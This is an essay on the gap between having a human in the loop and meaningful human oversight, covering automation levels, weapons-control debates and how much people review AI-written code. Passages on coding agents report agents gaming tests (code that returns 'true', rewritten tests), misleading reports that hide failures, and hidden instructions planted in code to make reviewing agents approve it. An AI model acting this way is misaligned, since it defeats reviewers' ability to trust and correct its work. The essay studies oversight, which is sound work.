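# Having a human in the loop versus meaningful human oversight of AI-generated work

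## What does "human in the loop" tell us about a system?

"Human in the loop" usually means that an automated process cannot produce its result until a person acts. For example, a doctor signs off an AI system's reading of a scan, or a programmer approves code that an AI system has written. Companies and regulators often present this arrangement as a safeguard, reasoning that a person who must approve a result can also reject it.

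The phrase "human in the loop" describes where in a process a person acts, regardless of what that person knows. Effective oversight also requires the person to have the information, ability, authority and motive to detect a bad result and change it. A person can make the final decision without being able to tell a good result from a bad one. This problem is pressing in software, where AI systems produce work faster than people can properly read it.

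### Where the phrase comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" comes from engineering. In the 1940s, British and American engineers published the first models of a human operator inside a control system, for tanks and aircraft (Sheridan, 2020, *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*). They described the operator with the same kinds of equations they used for machines. A gunner, for example, sees where the barrel points, compares that with the target, turns a handle and looks again. Signals travel around this loop, and the gunner is one of the components they pass through.

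Computers later took over the inner part of such loops. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a person sets goals and limits and a machine with its own sensors does the task. Pilots and air traffic controllers have argued for years about when an operator should stay "in the loop" and when the operator can safely manage the automation instead.

The debate over autonomous weapons gave the phrase a second meaning, about permission to use force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three positions that writers now apply far beyond weapons. With a human *in* the loop, a robot can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it needs no human input.

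Human Rights Watch already recognised that placing a person in or on the loop might guarantee little control. The operator of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, receives a recommended response and must decide almost instantly whether to fire. According to the military writer Peter W. Singer, the operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming mortar rounds, has half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop has so little real supervision over it that they are effectively out of the loop. A US Defense Department directive of 2012 blurred the line further because, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, it used the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons both with and without a human supervisor.

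Machine learning more or less reverses these roles. There the human in the loop is often a helper who labels the examples a model has picked out as the ones it is least sure of, so that the model can learn from them. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira et al., 2023) sorts such methods by who controls the learning, from the system itself to human experts. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur et al., 2024) looks instead at who controls the decision. It classes a video recommender as a human-in-the-loop system because people offer corrections but the AI decides what to show. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" for the case of a physician who prescribes steroids for a painful knee, gets an automated warning that the patient is diabetic, and decides whether to change the prescription. In the weapons debate, "human in the loop" would instead refer to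 the person who gives the command.

Other definitions are much broader. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) uses the term for human oversight mechanisms at any stage of a system's life, from data collection to use of the finished model. By that definition, someone who labelled training photographs three years ago and someone who approves a decision today are both humans in the loop.

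*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these meanings, which used to apply to different people, now all apply to the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. This makes them harder to keep apart. The user has to prevent accidents, as a pilot does, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator does, and the developer may use the user's responses to train the next model. A single click on "allow" can serve all three purposes, and it may be a good training signal even if it is worthless as a safety check.

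In everyday use, keeping colleagues in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think this sense causes much of the harm, because it lets access to information pass for control. In a true control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery. They find no such return path in most systems that make decisions about people. They accept that systems which learn from human feedback contain a real loop, but it was designed to improve the model, not to provide oversight. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", is their word for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look good.

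### From approval to veto

By 1978, engineers had more precise terms than "in" and "out" of the loop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later writers usually credit that report with the idea of *levels of automation*, a scale running from a person who does everything to a machine that does everything. The scale has several versions, most with ten steps. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, printed a nine-step version and used it to argue that staying in the loop is not a binary choice. The table below adds a right-hand column to that version, showing what happens if the person does nothing.

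| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
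| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and ignores the person | The computer acts |

Although the scale rises in even steps, the right-hand column changes only once, between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the work stops if the person is absent or distracted. From level 6, it goes ahead anyway. A careless approver fails by pressing the button, whereas a careless supervisor fails just by looking away. An approval at least shows that someone pressed a button, while the lack of a veto might mean either that the supervisor agreed or that they weren't watching.

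Level 7 shows why the everyday sense of "in the loop", being kept informed, is misleading. At this level of the scale, the computer always informs the person, but the person has no power to stop anything.

Industry seems to be moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected this change. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and thought that companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Such a change can look like only a difference of degree.

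### Gates and switches

Wilson and colleagues would prefer to stop describing decision systems in terms of loops. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the familiar terms but defines them by cause and effect, so they can be used without identifying an actual loop.

By their definition, a person is *in the loop* of a process if no run of it can effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. Someone is *on the loop* if every run in which nobody outside the process steps in still produces an output, but that person could intervene to prevent, modify or override it. A person whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become, because the output cannot take effect without it.

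The difference between an approver and a supervisor is easy to miss when watching them work. A supervisor who steps in and changes a decision becomes necessary to that outcome, just as an approver would be. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what happens when the person does not act. A supervisor who watches and lets things pass is not necessarily idle. Baum and Laux point out that such watching makes no causal difference to a sound output, but that the supervisor would have resisted a defective one.

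Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on which process one is asking about, so there may be no single answer for the whole system. One example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

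The braking case brings in timing. Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can intervene:

- **During the run** (*synchronous*). The person can correct an output before it takes effect. The delay may be long: an office that holds decisions for a week, so that someone can look through them and pull any out, still belongs here.
- **Afterwards** (*asynchronous*). The person reads logs or audits past decisions, and can change how the system behaves next time. The decisions under review have already had their effects.
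- **In advance** (*anticipatory*). The person sets limits on what the system may do, sees how it behaves in use, and revises them.

Only intervention while the system is running can stop a particular bad output. But Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. The person then judges whether the range of permitted decisions is right instead of judging single decisions, and this arguably takes more knowledge of the system.

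None of these positions is enough to count as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, and in a position to intervene in it, in a way that substantially reduces the risks from the AI. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but is not an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better. The distinction matters legally because Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring real capacity to oversee, but the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as mainly requiring a gate.

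They also make a stronger claim, that oversight is by its nature a switch role, so an approver who oversees well is doing two jobs. This seems partly a matter of wording, since an approver who studies each output and rejects the bad ones is overseeing in any ordinary sense. But they also have a practical worry that a person whose click keeps the process moving is part of that process, and may be too involved in it to judge it impartially.

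### The same positions in software

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes and changes software by taking many steps itself, such as editing files and running commands. It often delivers its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a body of code that is submitted for review. *Merging* the pull request makes the change part of the product. While it works, the agent may also show its user *permission prompts*, which are requests to allow a single action, such as deleting a file.

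The language model is only one part of such an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the software around the model, called the harness, as the part that supplies tools, memory, permissions and approval gates. Where the human fits into the process therefore depends largely on how the harness is configured, and a team can change that in an afternoon without changing the model.

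One programmer can hold every position at once. She is a gate for a single command when the agent needs her permission to run it, and a gate for a merge if the project requires her approval. If she watches the agent edit files and can press stop, she is a switch for the editing. She might also intervene afterwards, by reading the week's merged changes on Fridays, and in advance, by listing the commands that the agent may run without asking. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and their warning applies to each of these positions.

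### Three people approve a refund rule

Suppose an online shop promises a refund on anything returned within 30 days of delivery. The shop asks a coding agent to tidy the code that applies this rule. The agent opens a pull request titled "Simplify refund date check" and writes in the summary that the code is shorter, the rule is unchanged and all tests pass. A person must approve the change before the shop merges it.

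That person could be Ines, Tom or Ruth. Ines reads the title. Tom reads the agent's summary. Ruth reads the changed code and the shop's written policy, and runs a test that a colleague wrote from the policy without seeing the agent's work. The agent has done the job correctly, so each of them would find nothing wrong and press the same approve button, and the log entry would be the same. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, all three would count as identical gates.

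Now suppose the agent has made a mistake, and the new code counts the 30 days from the date of the *order*. The title is the same, so Ines approves. The summary is also the same, because the agent misread the rule and described its work accordingly. The agent's own tests pass because the parcel arrives on the day of the order in all of them, so Tom approves. Ruth's test has a customer who orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 12 March and returns it on 5 April, which is 24 days after delivery and 35 days after the order. The policy grants this refund but the new code refuses it, so Ruth sends the change back.

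What makes Ruth's approval worth having is that she would have withheld it from the faulty version. One can put rough numbers on this with the *detection rate*, the share of bad outputs that a reviewer rejects. If a fraction *b* of all changes is bad, and a reviewer has detection rate *d* and never rejects a good change, then the share of bad changes among those approved is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)].

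In an invented example, 10 of 100 changes are bad. Ines approves everything, so her *d* is zero and 10 per cent of the changes she approves are bad, the same as with no reviewer. If Ruth catches eight of the bad changes and approves all 90 good ones, two of the 92 changes she approves are bad, or about 2 per cent. The assumption that she approves all the good changes matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but be no use to the shop.

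Tom's case is harder to classify. He would have caught the problem from the summary alone if the agent had changed the rule deliberately and reported it, and if he had known the policy. But he cannot catch errors that the agent does not notice or does not report, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, including reports that conceal failures. They write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that human "can independently see into the loop". Ruth has *independent evidence*, evidence about the output that does not come from the system that produced it, while Tom relies on the agent's description of its own work. Baum and Laux allow for this kind of difference when they observe that two people in the same causal role may form their judgments independently of the system or through it.

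The shop could also put its reviewer on the loop by letting the agent merge its own changes unless somebody objects within a day. Ruth, with her test, would still stop the faulty refund rule. Even with only the power to object, she would protect customers better than Ines does when her approval is required. But if Ruth were ill that day, the change would go through, whereas before it would have waited for her.

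## Can people be moved step by step away from the work AI produces?

A software team that lets its coding agent merge changes unless somebody objects has moved its reviewer one step back from the work. Many programmers now think people can keep taking such steps until nobody reads the code. They don't consider this careless because programmers have already done something similar with compilers, which translate code in a language such as C into the instructions a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads those instructions today.

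Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers used to check the machine code that their tools produced, and they stopped once compilers had become reliable.
2. It was safe to stop because they could check the program at a higher level, by reading their own source code and testing what the program did.
3. Teams can now build higher-level checks for the code that AI agents write.
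4. So people can stop reading that code and work on specifications, which describe what the software should do, and later on goals alone.

Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) that their compilers produced, then learned to trust the compilers and stopped looking. Dash expects AI-written code will likewise appear "with no direct inspection from the people who are directing its creation". The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, quoted by Reece in *Read the code*, says more bluntly that "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming".

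The most ambitious version comes from Schmidt (2026), in *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*. Schmidt is a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, and senior engineers keep telling him that they can't ship code they don't understand. He replies that they never understood it. Few Python programmers could say what their program does inside the machine. They trust the layers underneath because those layers behave predictably, and each new layer has "absorbed" chores from the one below. In 2008 Schmidt managed developers who spent a lot of time tuning garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory, because their website could hang for ten seconds under load. Almost nobody does that work now. Schmidt writes that "AI is the next absorption event, and the thing being absorbed is code".

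### The steps

Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* (2026) names the steps. Shapiro had watched dozens of companies try to use AI for coding, and borrowed the format from the levels of driving automation that the American road safety agency drew up in 2013. There are six levels despite the title, because the count starts at zero. The table below draws on two summaries, Willison's note on *The Five Levels* and Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

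| Level | Shapiro's image | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code and approves whatever the AI adds |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Mostly reviews code that AI has written |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the work |
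| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and gets software back |

The factory is called "dark" because robots don't need lights. Somebody reads the code at every level up to 3, but the description of level 4 doesn't mention anyone reading it.

When a company moves people away gradually, its success at level 3 shows only how an agent performs with a reviewer, who may have been catching its mistakes. To learn how the agent would perform alone, the company would have to record which mistakes its reviewers caught and how bad they were. Those records would still leave out any mistakes the reviewers missed. Phoenix makes the related point that the level a team can safely reach depends more on the checks built into its code repository than on the developer or the model.

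Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, describes much the same move in terms of loops. People run a "why loop", in which they turn an idea into working software, look at the result and revise the idea. A "how loop" beneath it produces the code, the tests and whatever else is needed. Someone *outside* the how loop asks for an outcome and leaves the rest to the agents, someone *in* it inspects the code, and someone *on* it maintains the harness, by which Morris means the specifications, quality checks and instructions that guide the agents.

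Maintaining the harness is mostly what Baum and Laux would call intervening in advance. To fix the shop's faulty refund rule, a person in Morris's loop corrects the date, while a person on the loop adds a check that uses a late delivery, which every future change must also pass.

As a further step, Morris suggests that agents could review the results of each run and recommend improvements to the harness, with scores for risk, cost and benefit. People might eventually let those with good enough scores go through automatically. Morris admits that this could end up looking a lot like people out of the loop. By then, people would no longer be judging the code or many of the checks.

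### More code than anyone can read

The amount of code AI writes creates the pressure to take these steps. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing over 80 per cent of the new production code that the company merged. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites a securities filing that put Claude's share of code contributions above 90 per cent in September. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

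Code review already took a lot of time before this. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Google for the estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on it. The low end is four hours of a 40-hour week. If reviewing time grew in step with a 45-fold increase in code, those four hours would become 180, more than the 168 hours in a week. This calculation is crude, since AI-written code may be padded or easy to skim, but no plausible correction would give developers time to read everything as carefully as before.

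Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its model research and development in August 2026, up from practically nothing in February. This is a better sign of how far people have stepped back than figures on who wrote the code, which don't show who read it. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that leading means the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, though still under human supervision. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the time. It has urged other developers to publish the same measures so that people can compare them.

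Some individual programmers have also stopped reading most of the code their AI agents write. Reece quotes Peter Steinberger, who runs many agents at once and watches their output stream past, as saying "most code I don't read". We can't tell from this alone whether he has replaced reading with anything as good.

### A factory with the lights off

StrongDM, which sold software that controls who may access which computer systems, has described in some detail what it put in place of people reading code. Mistakes in its software could let intruders in. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues started a team whose charter required them to keep their hands off the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's two rules are that humans must not write code and must not review it. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer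 per day on AI has room for improvement.

The team's confidence came from a change it noticed in late 2024, after Anthropic updated its Claude 3.5 model. The new model's work tended to get more correct over a long task, whereas earlier models' mistakes had piled up until the program no longer worked.

Even so, the agents didn't get far until the team gave them tests, and then they began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that simply returns "true". If the online shop's function for deciding whether a customer gets a refund were tested only on customers who should get one, code that always returned "true" would pass every test and give everybody a refund. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its code if the two are stored in the same place.

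The team's solution was *scenarios*, its term for stories about somebody using the software from start to finish. The team often kept these stories outside the codebase, much like a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned anything general. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the approach to hiring an outside team to attack the product, which is expensive but effective at finding faults.

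The team also stopped using a simple pass or fail, because much of its software contains language models and the same request can go differently from one run to the next. Instead, the team measures *satisfaction*, the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge which runs do.

A satisfaction score is only as good as its judge. Suppose a fraction *p* of runs really do satisfy the user, and the judge passes all of these but also passes a fraction *f* of the bad runs. The measured satisfaction is then

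*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 90 runs in 100 are good and the judge passes all of those and half the bad ones, the score is 95 per cent. The score can rise because the software has improved or because its failures have become harder for the judge to spot. Failed runs also count equally unless somebody adds weights, so a clumsy error message would lower the score as much as a stranger gaining access to the payroll.

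StrongDM's team needed somewhere safe to run thousands of scenarios. Its product had to work with Slack, Jira, Google Drive, the login service Okta and other services that limit how often a program can call them, and some failures would be dangerous to test on the live versions. So the team had agents build working copies, which it called the Digital Twin Universe. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, understood that the team gave agents a service's public documentation and had them write an imitation. Simulated employees then asked for access to things in a simulated Slack. McCarthy reports that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour this way.

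The copies could easily have become one more thing that the agents both wrote and checked. To reduce that risk, Jay Taylor, who created the copies, had the agents aim for full compatibility with the popular public code libraries that programs use to connect to many of the services. People outside the team had written those libraries for the real services, so compatibility with them was some independent evidence that a copy behaved like the original. The libraries probably couldn't reveal quirks that neither they nor the documentation covered.

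So the factory involves much more than a decision to stop looking. People still decide what the software is for, and the index of StrongDM's *Factory* site reserves human effort for stating that intent and for "systems-level correction". The scenarios are like Ruth's test of the refund rule, but on a much larger scale.

Willison found the demonstrations impressive, but McCarthy's account doesn't show whether the method was as good as careful human review. It includes no count of defects, before or after release, and no comparison with a team that reviewed its code. Willison also calculated that $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer, and thought the method far less interesting at that price.

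### What became of the factory

Delinea, a company that sells access controls for people and machines, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, soon after McCarthy described the factory in February. The announcement, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026), is about StrongDM's access technology and does not mention the factory.

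Two weeks later, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced a joint product for "AI Software Factories". When an agent reaches a risky step, such as putting new code into live use, a person has to authorise it with a physical key before the agent can continue. The product includes StrongDM ID, which the factory's site lists among the things built by its team, the same team that banned human review.

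These two things are compatible because the key proves only that a particular person approved the step. Ines could press it as easily as Ruth. Delinea didn't say in either announcement whether its own engineers still follow the no-review rule.

McCarthy has since left to found Diffusion. His speaker profile on the conference site Sched describes its business as software factories for "high-consequence settings". Neither the sale nor the new company is evidence of how many bugs the first factory let through.

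### Agents that review agents

Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, proposes that an independent agent, instead of a person, review code written by another agent. People would step in only if the reviewing agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold. Most changes would need only the reviewing agent's approval.

The case begins with the four goals that studies give for code review: finding defects, keeping to a consistent style, spreading knowledge within a team, and keeping everyone aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply. They can read the whole test suite and the history of every function, where a person typically sees only the lines that changed. They can also write explanations on demand, and they don't get tired.

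Monperrus is harsher about the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must review it. He calls this a dead end because the person can't keep up and ends up approving whatever looks right. In that case, the company loses much of the speed of AI and gains little assurance.

Experiments can measure how much human reviewers catch. If Monperrus is right that they don't catch much, agents would be easier to prefer, but that wouldn't show that agents are good enough. *The End of Code Review* draws on existing studies and has no new experiment that replaced mandatory review with agents and counted the resulting failures.

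Monperrus takes seriously the objection that an agent might silently approve a bad change. He would use several agents, preferably based on different models, and require them all to agree. Three agents that each catch 80 per cent of bad changes would all miss only 0.8 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 20 per cent, the same as a single agent, if they shared the same blind spots. Monperrus recognises this danger when models from one family both write and review the code, and he recommends specialised models for security checks.

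Requiring agreement also holds up some good changes. If each of the three wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good changes, again independently, about 14 per cent of good changes will meet an objection. People will have to look at those or send them back.

Reviewing agents are also open to a form of attack that human reviewers don't face. Someone can hide instructions in a comment or other text within the code, telling the agent to approve it. Monperrus says no defence fully solves this. He thinks people should settle ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, when they write the requirements, and should watch for problems after release.

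He leaves people in charge of unusual architecture, high-risk changes, regulated code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on "requirements that no agent has been given access ...". That last exception may be bigger than it looks. The shop's refund policy was written down, so a reviewing agent with a copy could have caught the wrong date as Ruth did. An agent without a copy would have seen tidy code and passing tests. It might have had no sign that a requirement was missing, and so no reason to flag the change.

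Companies are building products along these lines anyway. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. The sales pitch is that teams can now generate code much faster than they can review it.

### What compilers promise

The comparison with compilers is meant to show that all this is normal. Reece objects that compilers are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and never make decisions about an app's design. An essay from htmx, a web-programming project, calls the comparison a category error and adds two more differences. People keep the source code they compile but often don't keep their prompts. A compiler's output is always machine code, a narrow domain, while a language model can produce almost any kind of software.

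Determinism seems to me the least important of these. A team could set up a model to give identical output every time, but that wouldn't correct a wrong refund rule. Schmidt also replies, reasonably, that programmers already live with plenty of unpredictability. The Go language is designed to shuffle the order in which it goes through certain collections, and a database may run the same query differently from one day to the next.

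Those examples help to show what is special about a compiler, which may change how a program reaches an answer but must not change the answer. The database may change how it finds the matching records, but the query still determines which records match. Go doesn't guarantee the order, so programmers know not to rely on it. Schmidt also describes a programmer who writes one loop inside another and doesn't realise that the compiler has turned both into a single instruction. The program still works even though the programmer's picture of the machine is wrong.

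Nothing comparable connects a prompt to a program. The shop promises a refund on anything returned within 30 days of delivery, but that sentence doesn't specify whether the customer must post the item by day 30 or the shop must receive it by then, or which delivery counts if an order comes in two parcels. An agent has to choose, and different choices give different programs that all fit the sentence. A compiler never has to make these choices, because a programmer has already made them in the source code.

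Keeping the prompt only partly helps. StrongDM published one of its tools, Attractor, as three detailed specification documents with no code, and suggested that readers give them to any coding agent they like. That preserves the source, which is consistent with htmx's position. But readers using different agents will probably get different programs, and each will need to check whether theirs works.

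Schmidt's better reply is that engineers who insist on reading code are really defending their control over the software, and that they can exercise this control through the specification instead. A team can review and revise a specification and hold someone responsible for it. I think this is right but incomplete. Editing the specification controls the software only to the extent that the code follows it, and the team needs the checks to find out whether it does.

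### When the checks pass

Checks can pass for bad reasons. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, warns that an agent may change the test instead of fixing the code. He also describes a problem that is harder to catch. Someone asks an agent to add GitHub login, but the login screen has room for only three options, so the agent removes one that customers wanted. The new option works, and a test for it passes.

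Somebody therefore has to judge whether the checks are any good. If another agent does it, the same question arises about that agent. Advocates of the factory sensibly stop this regress by letting people read the scenarios. A few hundred stories about users are much easier to read than a few hundred thousand lines of code, and someone who knows the business but can't program could read them. For many products, this may well be a better use of a person's time than skimming code.

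Testing with scenarios works only for situations that somebody thought to include. A thousand scenarios would not reveal the shop's error if all of them had same-day delivery. A person reading the code might notice the word "order" where "delivery" belonged, but might not.

Osmani's own practice is somewhere in between. He doesn't think people can realistically read everything, so he keeps what he calls a lights-on factory, where people decide the intent at the start and review the work where the risk is highest. In one trial on a small film app, a feature that passed all its checks took 7 minutes. Another took 56 because the checks caught real problems and rejected it twice, and a person had to make a decision. On a different project, he approved a feature whose tests passed, then went back a few days later to adjust it and found that he couldn't explain how it worked.

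Schmidt expects such troubles to fade, as the garbage-collection pauses did. AI-written code has improved quickly, and some of today's complaints will soon be out of date. But I expect obvious failures to disappear sooner than ones few people notice. A website that hangs for ten seconds gets everyone's attention, while a refund rule that wrongly turns away a few customers a week may go unreported, and engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about.

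### Abstraction and delegation

Much of the disagreement clears up if we separate *abstraction* from *delegation*. In an abstraction, someone gives a precise instruction and the layer below guarantees to carry it out, whatever the input, as when a programmer writes in C. In a delegation, someone gives an instruction that leaves choices open and the recipient makes them, as when a manager asks an engineer to sort out the refund page.

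At level 4, as Shapiro describes it, the programmer becomes something like an engineering manager and delegates the work. People delegate important work all the time, and there's nothing wrong with it. But managers look at the person's record, ask for evidence, and check more closely when a mistake would be serious. They don't usually justify delegating by pointing out that they never read machine code.

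Schmidt concedes in a footnote that every abstraction "leaks", so someone occasionally has to understand the layer below, and says that a few specialists will keep maintaining that layer. A compiler's specialists maintain one set of translation rules that millions of programs use, so when one user finds a bug, they fix it for everyone. Specialists at Anthropic or OpenAI can improve the model that wrote the shop's refund code, but they don't maintain the code itself, so the shop has to find any errors in it.

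Trust in a delegate has to rest on evidence about results, and we can roughly estimate how much evidence a factory produces. If software fails in a fraction *q* of uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which equals 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. StrongDM could run that many scenarios in about an hour.

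The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judge recognises failures. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a shop that handles 10,000 returns a day could still get ten wrong every day. That may be acceptable for a shop, since the customers can complain and get their money.

A delegation can sometimes be turned into an abstraction. If someone writes a precise specification and a computer-checked proof shows that the code meets it, nobody needs to read the code to know that it does. Someone still needs to read the specification, because code can be proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong, such as one that counts from the wrong day.

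### Decisions about people

The argument is much weaker when the AI system makes decisions about people. The refund rule was easy to test because the shop had already decided the right answer, and anyone with a calendar could work it out. A benefits office, though, might have an AI system decide whether applicants have made "reasonable efforts" to find work. The office can simulate a million applicants, but it still needs someone to say which of them made reasonable efforts, and two experienced caseworkers may disagree.

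Sometimes no one finds out whether a decision was right. If a bank refuses someone a loan, it doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid it. The bank has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so the system could turn away good customers for years while its results looked excellent.

It is also unclear who has to be satisfied under StrongDM's measure. The user of ordinary software is often the person it is supposed to help, but in the benefits office the user is the office, and the applicant may never see the system. A model that judged runs from the office's point of view could give a high score to a quick, neatly written refusal of a valid claim.

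Some of the argument carries over. Tests can show whether a system copied an applicant's income correctly, applied a fixed age limit, or gave different answers to two applications that were identical except for the name. Once the tests were good, people could reasonably stop checking those things by hand. Monperrus suggests settling ethical questions in the requirements and then monitoring the results, which would also help an office decide what to test. But if nobody considered an applicant's circumstances when writing the requirements, somebody needs to consider them now, and monitoring will come too late if the rent is due this week.

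## What makes human control meaningful?

A benefits office that wants someone to consider each applicant's circumstances has to decide what that person must know and be able to do. Diplomats and philosophers have worked on the same problem with weapons for more than a decade. They call the right kind of involvement *meaningful human control*, a term that began as a demand in that debate.

### The fire button

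In 2013, Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, asked the UK government to insist on "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many states and scholars took up the phrase. It sounded more exact than "human in the loop", and the word "meaningful" ruled out control in name only.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, set out the two convictions behind the idea of meaningful human control. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without clear awareness of what is going on, doesn't have substantive control. Roff and Moyes wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. They wanted its user to have accurate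 information about the weapon, the surroundings and the intended result, and to be able to act in time. They also wanted somebody to be accountable.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes three components of meaningful human control. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the military must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained the operators, so that they can control it effectively. Design and training happen months or years before an attack, so an operator can lose control because of someone else's earlier mistake.

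The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Its Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon and situation. Judgment is also a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can judge carefully whether to launch a weapon and then be unable to affect anything it does.

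### What states have agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair used a "rolling text" that delegations revised at each session (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

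By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states would limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it makes by itself. They would ensure that it could not significantly change its own mission without a person, and that somebody could switch it off in time. They would also train operators in its limits and take measures against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the chair's earlier question to states about whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

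Campaigners thought the draft was too weak. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch cared less about which term states chose than about an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. It also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. This deletion directly affects what the weapon's operator can know.

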